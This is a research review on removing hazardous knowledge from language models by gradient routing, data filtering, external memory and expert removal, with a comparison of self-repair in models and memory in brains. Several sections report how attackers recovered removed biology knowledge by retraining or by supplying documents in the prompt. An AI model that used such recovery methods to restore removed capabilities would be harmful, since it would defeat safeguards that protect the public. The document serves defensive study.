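Gradient routing works even when some labels are missing, which is surprising because an unlabelled forest story can change any weight. Cloud and colleagues explain this by what they call *absorption*: labelled examples build features in the chosen region that are useful for the whole topic. These features are also active on unlabelled text, where they reduce the model's errors and leave less for the other weights to learn.

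A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose it predicts a word with strength $a + b$, where $a$ is in the removable region and $b$ is not, and the correct strength is 1. Both weights start at zero, and each example moves one or both in proportion to the remaining error. Half of the examples have labels and move only $a$, while the other half move $a$ and $b$ equally. As a result, $a$ moves twice as far as $b$, and they end at 2/3 and 1/3. Deleting $a$ then leaves a third of the association. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled examples and trained a model with only $b$, the unlabelled half would have pushed $b$ to 1. In general, when a share $u$ of the examples has no label, routing leaves $u/(1+u)$ of the association, while filtering leaves all of it.

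Real networks may do better than this, because neurons in the region can come to respond to the topic more strongly than other neurons do. Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested for absorption by measuring gradients. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, using masks to direct what it learned from the Spanish into chosen weights. They then turned off the masks and measured the gradients that new text produced in each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish text affected mainly the chosen weights and English text the rest, as absorption predicts. But in the remaining weights, the gradients from Spanish were only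 slightly smaller than those from English, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up there. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to gradients on their way back through the activations, which also changes the gradients that reach other weights and lets some labelled text update weights outside the region. Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, masks the gradients of the weights themselves. It treats three kinds of text differently:

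| Training text | During prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to remove | Whole model active | Removable weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | Removable weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model active | All weights |

Text labelled as harmless teaches the model to manage without the removable weights, so that deleting them later does less damage.

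In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 254-million-weight model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They wanted to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out articles that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

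At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. This may be because an article on medicine contains some biology along with much else. The strict filter discards the whole article and the weak filter keeps it all, but masking can absorb part of the biology and let the model learn the rest of the article. Masking reduced general knowledge by as much as losing 5% or 6% of the training compute would.

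Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its error on biology fell to that of a model trained on everything. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method applied after training that scrambles activations.

| How the biology was removed | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
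| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked model needed about two thirds as much biology text to recover the subject as an ordinary model reads when first learning it. This looks much more like learning from scratch than uncovering hidden knowledge. A little of the resistance to relearning may come from the masked model being slightly weaker overall. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general ability, it relearned about as fast as the one with the weak filter.

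The Spanish experiments tested labelling errors more precisely, because the researchers could choose how many labels to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, a model with 64 million weights read 144 million Spanish tokens without labels. After its removable weights were deleted, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights.

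The result is striking, but languages are unusually easy to separate. Spanish and English share few words, while dangerous and ordinary biology share most of their vocabulary. The models were also too small to test meaningfully for hazardous skills, so all the results measure how well a model predicts text rather than what it can help someone do.

### Larger models with several removable parts

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested gradient routing in models with up to 5 billion weights. They added four small modules to every MLP layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, without training separate models.

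Each model's score was its *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training at which the ordinary model predicted the same text equally well. A score of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Scores for removed subjects rarely approach zero, because much of a virology article can be predicted from general patterns of English. In an earlier test with children's stories, even a model trained without any text on a topic scored 0.65 on it.

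When every document had a label, switching off a gradient-routed module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. A simpler approach, training a model without the four subjects and then teaching each one to a small LoRA adapter, also worked about as well. When half of the training text had no label, gradient routing scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85 (lower is better). Gradient routing's clearest advantage is therefore with incomplete labels, although it also worked better than adapters when several subjects were switched on together.

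In Roland and colleagues' retraining test, the modular model again resisted about as well as a filtered one. However, the attacker had only about half a million tokens, far fewer than Shilov's group used. Roland's group also ran the largest models only once, and they don't know whether the separation survives the instruction and preference training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

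### Leaving the data out

The most obvious way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of all documents. A gentler filter, used for the last stage of training, sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

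The filtered models resisted retraining for 10,000 steps on as many as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. This result is the strongest evidence of durability for any of these methods, partly because the models are much larger than Shilov's and the questions directly test knowledge of hazardous subjects.

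Filtering can also target individual tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less harm to other knowledge for the same loss of medical ability. The effect grew with model size. They estimate that their largest filtered models were about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

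It is unclear how much labelling errors will matter for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if there is enough training compute. Shilov and colleagues expect the opposite, because research on data poisoning suggests that a roughly constant number of bad documents can influence a model of any size. They also point out that if a classifier were tuned to catch 98% of the hazardous biology in O'Brien's work, only 44% of what it flagged would be hazardous. A developer with good labels and no need for the hazardous knowledge has little reason to use anything more complicated than filtering. Gradient routing makes more sense when labels are patchy, or when trusted users need a version of the model that keeps the knowledge.

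Neither approach stops a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous biological information supplied there, for instance by a search tool. Another kind of safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

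### Keeping facts in a database

A developer can also build a model that looks facts up instead of memorising them. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn during pretraining to query an external database. The developer can then remove a fact by deleting its database entry. In a test with invented authors, deletion removed the chosen facts without harming the model's other abilities, while the unlearning method NPO did some harm. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports a similar result for a later version of the design.

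In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked whether deleted facts were gone. They deleted each fact under all its known names and asked about it twice, once with the database available and once without. If the model still answered correctly without the database, the fact must have been in its weights. This happened in 0.11% of 12,228 cases.

More answers survived when the database was available. After the deletion, the model still answered 0.7% of the questions correctly using the database released with the original model, and 13.6% using one that Raeesi and Roed had filled with near-duplicates. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model could still find one that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government. The model had answered only about a third of these questions correctly before the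 deletion, so 13.6% means that roughly two fifths of its correct answers survived.

These results show that facts can be kept almost entirely out of a model's weights, and that removing a fact then requires finding every entry that reveals it. Raeesi and Roed tested the model only with prompts, so they didn't measure how easily someone could train the deleted facts into its weights.

### DeepSeek's Engram module

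*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a lookup table inside the model called Engram, after the neuroscientists' word. At each position, the Engram module converts the last two or three tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", into row numbers in very large tables. It retrieves the vectors stored in those rows, and a gate controls how much of them is added to the model's activations. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the released model of that name has 196 billion weights in two Engram modules.

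When DeepSeek's researchers switched off the module in a 27-billion-weight model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Many of its facts evidently depend on the module's tables. But the test disrupts a model that has never run without the tables, and because it removes everything in them at once, it doesn't show that anyone could find and delete a single fact.

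A lookup table may not hold a model's facts. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on two models called Metis-1.6, describes similar tables that the models learned not to use. Deleting all 1.8 billion weights in the larger model's tables had practically no effect on how well it predicted ordinary text.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing removal. It changed 2,000 facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with this kind of memory, by altering only the stored vectors. The model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97% of new paraphrases, with little damage to unrelated facts. Because the edits replaced facts, this success doesn't show that the old ones were gone. When the researchers disabled the changes for a fact, the model went back to favouring the old answer. This would have happened even if the edit had fully removed the old fact, because disabling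 the changes restored the original vectors.

Their other measurements suggest why removal could be difficult. The table is organised by short strings of words, not by facts. About 2% of the paraphrases used none of the vectors edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on paraphrases. On unrelated questions, more than 92% of the new errors involved a vector that the edits had changed.

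*Engram Injection* (2026) did test deletion, but in a separate memory bank with an address for each item, not in DeepSeek's module. After the researchers added facts about invented authors, the model recalled 98% of the ones they planned to remove. Deleting those items lowered this to 1% and left recall of the other facts at 97%. The model could recall almost none of these facts before they were added, so it had no other copy of them.

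Researchers have therefore tested removal from external databases and from a purpose-built memory bank. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether chosen facts can be recovered after being deleted from DeepSeek's Engram tables.

### Choosing what to remove in advance

Routing and filtering both require the developer to decide what is dangerous before training begins. If a model with a removable virology module turns out to give dangerous help with chemistry, there is no chemistry module to delete. A developer could prepare many modules as a precaution. Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 in a small model trained on children's stories and could still separate them, although the removed topics became somewhat easier to recover.

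Even completely removing a fact may not be enough if the model can work it out again. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has lost a fact only if nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a model seems to have lost the fact that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still holds that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place.

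To meet the stricter standard, a developer must also decide which of the fact's premises to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses this problem. Each premise may be harmless and useful on its own. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower skill than filtering can, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably damage others that depend on the same knowledge. The problem will probably get harder as models become better at reasoning.

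### Models that are already trained

Gradient routing can't undo earlier training, so it can't help with the many models that people have already downloaded. A developer might still be able to move a trained model's knowledge before releasing it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

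REX first finds the experts that the model uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies them as new, removable experts and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and the model processes general text without them. The router also learns to send the two kinds of text to different experts. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and uses RMU to target any remaining hazardous knowledge.

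On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, REX lowered accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and changed the model's general knowledge score by less than 3 points. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised accuracy to 42.8%. It raised the accuracy of a model treated with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%, almost back to the original model's 83.2%.

This is a large improvement, but REX has a weaker basis for removal than training-time routing, because the hazardous knowledge had already spread through the original experts and the shared attention weights. REX relies on that knowledge fading from the original experts and on RMU suppressing the rest. The fine-tuning procedure also helps, because the developer reattaches the removable experts before fine-tuning the full model and deletes them afterward, so they can absorb some of the hazardous knowledge that would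 otherwise return to the other weights. An outsider would retrain the released model without those experts, so its hazardous knowledge could return faster than these figures suggest.

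## Damage and recovery in brains and models compared

What a result in mice implies for language models depends on how closely the experiments match, so evidence that brains distribute memories does not by itself show that localized edits to models will fail. Unlearning researchers already borrow from the study of memory. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025), for example, likens its method to the ways people suppress a memory or forget something on purpose. But suppression only makes a memory harder to retrieve, so the comparison is not evidence that the method erases knowledge.

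### Which experiments correspond

| In animals | In language models | What both can show | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying or silencing neurons | Ablation (switching off a component) | Whether a behaviour needs that part | A brain may reorganise afterwards, but the model's other weights stay the same |
| Stimulating neurons marked during learning | Restoring or adding activations | Whether activity in one part can bring back a response | The marked neurons were active during learning, while the activations come from a later run |
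| Reviving a silent engram | Recovering knowledge after unlearning | Whether knowledge remains when ordinary cues fail | Retraining can teach the missing knowledge again, but light can't |
| Relapse after extinction | Rephrasing the prompt or retraining | Whether new learning only covers the old | Fear can return with time alone |

Neither stimulating neurons nor restoring activations shows that one part holds the whole memory, because the rest of the network has to produce the response. In the control experiments, stimulating randomly marked neurons did not make Roy and colleagues' mice freeze, whereas Wang and Veitch could often make a model more truthful by adding signals at randomly chosen attention heads. One likely reason for the difference is that Wang and Veitch searched for the best signal to add at each head. Light only makes the marked neurons fire, so the mouse experiment could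 not succeed by finding a signal that worked through the wrong cells.

The mask that Holmov and colleagues used to reverse edits is probably the closest match for a silent engram, because it brought back old answers without any training on those facts. Retraining is a looser match unless researchers test facts that were absent from the retraining data, as Deeb and Roger did. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) draws a similar parallel with human memory and predicts that, if unlearning suppresses answers but leaves the underlying pathways intact, the prompts that activate the most interconnected knowledge should still be the most likely to leak it.

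Some forms of relapse also have counterparts in language models. Renewal, in which fear returns in a different place, resembles an old answer that returns when the wording of a prompt changes. Reacquisition resembles retraining on the forgotten facts. Reinstatement, in which a shock alone revives the fear of a tone, is a little like retraining on some facts and recovering others. Spontaneous recovery, in which fear returns with time alone, has no counterpart, because a model's weights don't change while nobody is training it.

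### What happens when a model loses a layer

Ablation in models is the counterpart of Lashley's surgery, and it can be just as misleading. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers one at a time in a 7-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated each layer by replacing its output with the output it had produced for a different prompt.

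They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is missing. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since later layers may also rely on the missing output.

In some examples, removing attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle of the model, but on average they never restored all of it.

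The second change does not require a spare copy of the fact. Suppose two layers add 10 and 5 points to the score for "France", and a later layer always subtracts 40% of the total, which leaves 9. Without the first layer, the total is 5 and the later layer subtracts 2, which leaves 3. The score falls by 6 points instead of 10, even though the later layer applied the same rule both times and may hold no information about France.

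McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one. The cause is unclear. Some training methods randomly switch off components, which would make a model less dependent on them, but Chinchilla's training did not use these methods. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would have a similar result.

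Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect with single attention heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. They measured it in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the answer's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the contribution that was removed.

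Perhaps 30% of this repair came from rescaling. Just before a model produces its scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger.

Self-repair may also be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied six models from the Pythia family with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They switched off heads that carry "Mary" to the end of the prompt and divided the result into parts:

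$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost, and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. $R$ is the change in attention heads that normally lower the answer's score, $B$ is the change in all other components, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. When $D$ was 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model compensated for slightly more than the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a loss of about 0.38 logits reached the output.

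Most of the difference came from $R$. The smaller model normally suppressed the correct name's score much more, so it had more suppression to release. Compressing the heads to 4 bits per weight gave a similar trend, with 55% of the loss reaching the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. These prompts test whether a model can copy a name it has just read, so stored facts may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that self-repair in small models may not carry over to large ones.

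### Backup parts or released opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most apparent repair is opposition that was present before the damage. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured the contribution of later components.

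A part that switched on only in an emergency would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, then suddenly contribute more. Ahmad and colleagues found that contributions mostly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it favours neither answer, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. A component with a negative $\gamma$ opposes the signal, so its opposition shrinks as the signal does. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of the response range. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them with a negative $\gamma$. The researchers chose components whose weights were linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ among other components.

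The same formula could explain why some parts look like backups. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small seem unimportant when removed one at a time from the intact model. Ranking heads this way identified the backups with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. If a head's own contribution is 2 and its $\gamma$ is −2, it adds nothing when $\lambda$ is 1 and 2 points when $\lambda$ is 0. It would look idle in the intact model and important in the damaged one, even though its own contribution had not changed.

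Self-repair can occur because a component stops suppressing the answer or because it adds support of its own, and the difference matters when trying to remove a fact. If a component only stops suppressing the answer, it can't produce that answer once every source of it is gone. But a component that adds support may be another source, which an edit would also have to address. The size of self-repair alone doesn't distinguish the two, so it is weak evidence that the fact is stored redundantly.

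### Alternative routes to a fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* gives more direct evidence of redundancy. The researchers searched for recall paths using 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B could complete and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B could. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced Merkel's activations in some layers with those for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need Merkel's information in those layers. They repeated this until they could not drop another layer without losing the answer. The remaining layers formed a minimal path.

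They then allowed the path to finish later and found a different path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. On average, the original paths finished at about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, and the alternatives finished at about layers 14 and 18. For roughly a third of the facts, the first part of one path also worked with the last part of the other.

This is the best evidence here that blocking one path may leave another open. It doesn't show that there are two complete copies, because different paths can share layers, and an edit to a shared layer might disable both. The depth of the alternative paths also depended on the test. In Llama, they ended at about layer 18 instead of 14 when the researchers repeated the search without inserting the wrong person's activations.

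They suggest that edits can succeed away from a fact's location because the edits interrupt a necessary step in computing the fact. That probably explains some successful edits, but not ROME's success in GPT-J at layers far beyond the point where paths usually finished in Llama and Qwen. Edits at those layers could work by overriding the result, which doesn't require interrupting the computation.

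### What returns after pruning and retraining

Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, with no learning. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied slower recovery, through retraining. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to location names and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's accuracy score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 out of 1, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data.

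The location neurons were originally most concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most concentrated in an earlier one. Neurons that took on the concept tended to have responded to something similar before. For example, one neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

People sometimes compare a pruned model's recovery after retraining to a brain recovering from an injury. The result shows that a model can rebuild an ability in other neurons, but not that the ability survived the pruning. The retraining data contained labelled locations, so the model could have learned the task again, and the two passes it needed are not much fewer than the original three. The closest animal result is therefore a rat learning a new fear without its hippocampus, rather than a silent engram.

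It is also unclear how specific the damage was. In DistilGPT2, another small model, pruning the location neurons lowered accuracy from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. If the location neurons had been the main store of the concept in that model, removing them should have done more harm than removing random ones.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested selective removal in small networks that had learned two artificial skills. They ranked neurons by their importance for one skill and pruned the least important ones to remove the other skill, but often couldn't remove it completely. Even when they had pruned as many neurons as they could while preserving the wanted skill, a little more training brought back some of the unwanted one. How much returned depended on the random starting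 point of training, so two networks with the same skills could differ in how separable those skills were.

They got better results by changing the network before pruning it. They continued training on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} w_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights of one neuron, and here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages keeping neurons that do little for the wanted skill. With it, in the example they examined most closely, the researchers could prune more neurons and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. Distributed skills can evidently be removed, at least in a small network.

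The evidence for localization is weaker in a real language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 1B to specialise it in Python code. After some further training, removing random components worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. They did not check whether the pruned model had lost its other skills, so this part of the study provides little evidence about unlearning.

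### Lesions in a machine that engineers understand

Even perfect lesions can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers know how every part of this processor works. Jonas and Kording treated its 3,510 transistors as neurons and the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours.

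Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two games. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might mistakenly conclude that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, one of the games.

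If disabling a transistor makes Donkey Kong fail, that doesn't mean the transistor stores the game. The chip reads each game's instructions from memory, and its transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits. A game fails if it needs an operation that no longer works. Lesions to a language model could be misread in the same way. An attention head that carries information to the end of a prompt might be necessary for thousands of facts without storing any of them. A harmless lesion is also inconclusive, since a transistor that these three games don't need could be essential to a fourth.

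The chip doesn't learn, and it has much less redundancy than a brain, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Their experiment is therefore a poor guide to how brains or models store knowledge, but it shows that researchers can map the effects of every lesion and still not know where information is stored.

### How models differ from brains

McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know the complete causal structure of a neural network, down to each weight. They can read every value at once and intervene as often as they like, but individual weights have no obvious meaning. Neuroscientists, by contrast, can often describe what a neuron responds to but can't read or set all of its connections.

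Experiments on models are much cleaner than experiments on brains because researchers can read and change a model's weights exactly. They can make a thousand identical copies of a model, damage each one differently and undo the damage afterwards. They can't copy a mouse's brain, and the mouse may learn something from every test. A developer can also change weights in many layers at once and compare the result with the original. The same access helps attackers, since anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, retrain them and start again if the first attempt fails.

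Time also affects brains and models differently. An animal's brain consolidates memories on its own and can compensate for a silenced region within half an hour. The Hydra effect in models involves no rewiring and disappears as soon as the missing layer is restored. An edit to a model needs retesting after fine-tuning, but not merely because time has passed.

The memories differ too. A mouse can learn to fear a chamber in a few minutes, whereas a fact about a city may appear in thousands of a model's training documents. Different brain regions may also contribute different parts of a fear, so the number of regions involved is a poor guide to how many layers a model needs to link Paris to France. Researchers can ask a model about Paris in hundreds of ways, but they learn much less about what a mouse remembers from whether it freezes.

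### From distributed memories to failed edits

The argument from brains doesn't have to assume that models resemble them in detail. At its most persuasive, it treats both as examples of a general rule. Systems that learn by adjusting a huge number of connections spread what they learn across them, and therefore keep working when they lose a few. It then has four steps:

1. Brains distribute memories.
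2. Distributed memories survive local damage.
3. Language models distribute facts in a similar way.
4. A located edit will therefore fail to remove a fact.

There is good evidence for the first step in the case of a mouse's fear of a place, although the brain regions involved seem to work together rather than each store a copy of the memory.

That makes the second step doubtful, since it holds only when the storage is redundant. Lashley's rats kept their habits after small lesions, but Han's mice lost their fear when a few neurons in one region were destroyed. The most striking recoveries don't show that memories survived because they were distributed. Silent engrams and extinguished fears both came back through neurons that had been active in the original training, so something had survived in those neurons. These recoveries are a good reason to distrust an edit that only suppresses an answer,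 whether the memory is distributed or in one place.

Redundant recall paths and entangled skills support the third step, but not every result does. *AI Engram* (2026) reports that the traces of facts in a language model form a concentrated pattern rather than a random scatter. How widely knowledge is spread also depends on how it was stored. Han's group steered a memory into chosen neurons, and gradient routing can steer a topic into chosen weights. Researchers therefore have to measure the distribution in each case, and they can sometimes change it.

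The last step doesn't follow even if the other three are true. Located edits often succeed immediately, so "fail" can only mean that the fact remains recoverable. Located edits can also target more than one site. MEMIT already changes several layers, and a developer could go further by disabling the main path to a fact, finding the components that then become important, and disabling those too. Repeating this process would be much harder in a living brain.

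A defender of the argument can reply that nobody knows when such a search is complete, and that an attacker needs only one path the developer missed. Each further edit also risks damaging other knowledge that uses the same weights. These objections are serious, but they rest on experiments with models and would be just as serious if animal memories were stored in a single region.

The search for recall paths replaced activations without changing the weights, so it doesn't show how much editing every known path would achieve. Researchers could test this by editing all the known paths for a few hundred unrelated facts and then applying Deeb and Roger's retraining test. If the model still couldn't recall the facts left out of the retraining but kept its general ability, the number of paths would be a practical obstacle rather than a fundamental one.
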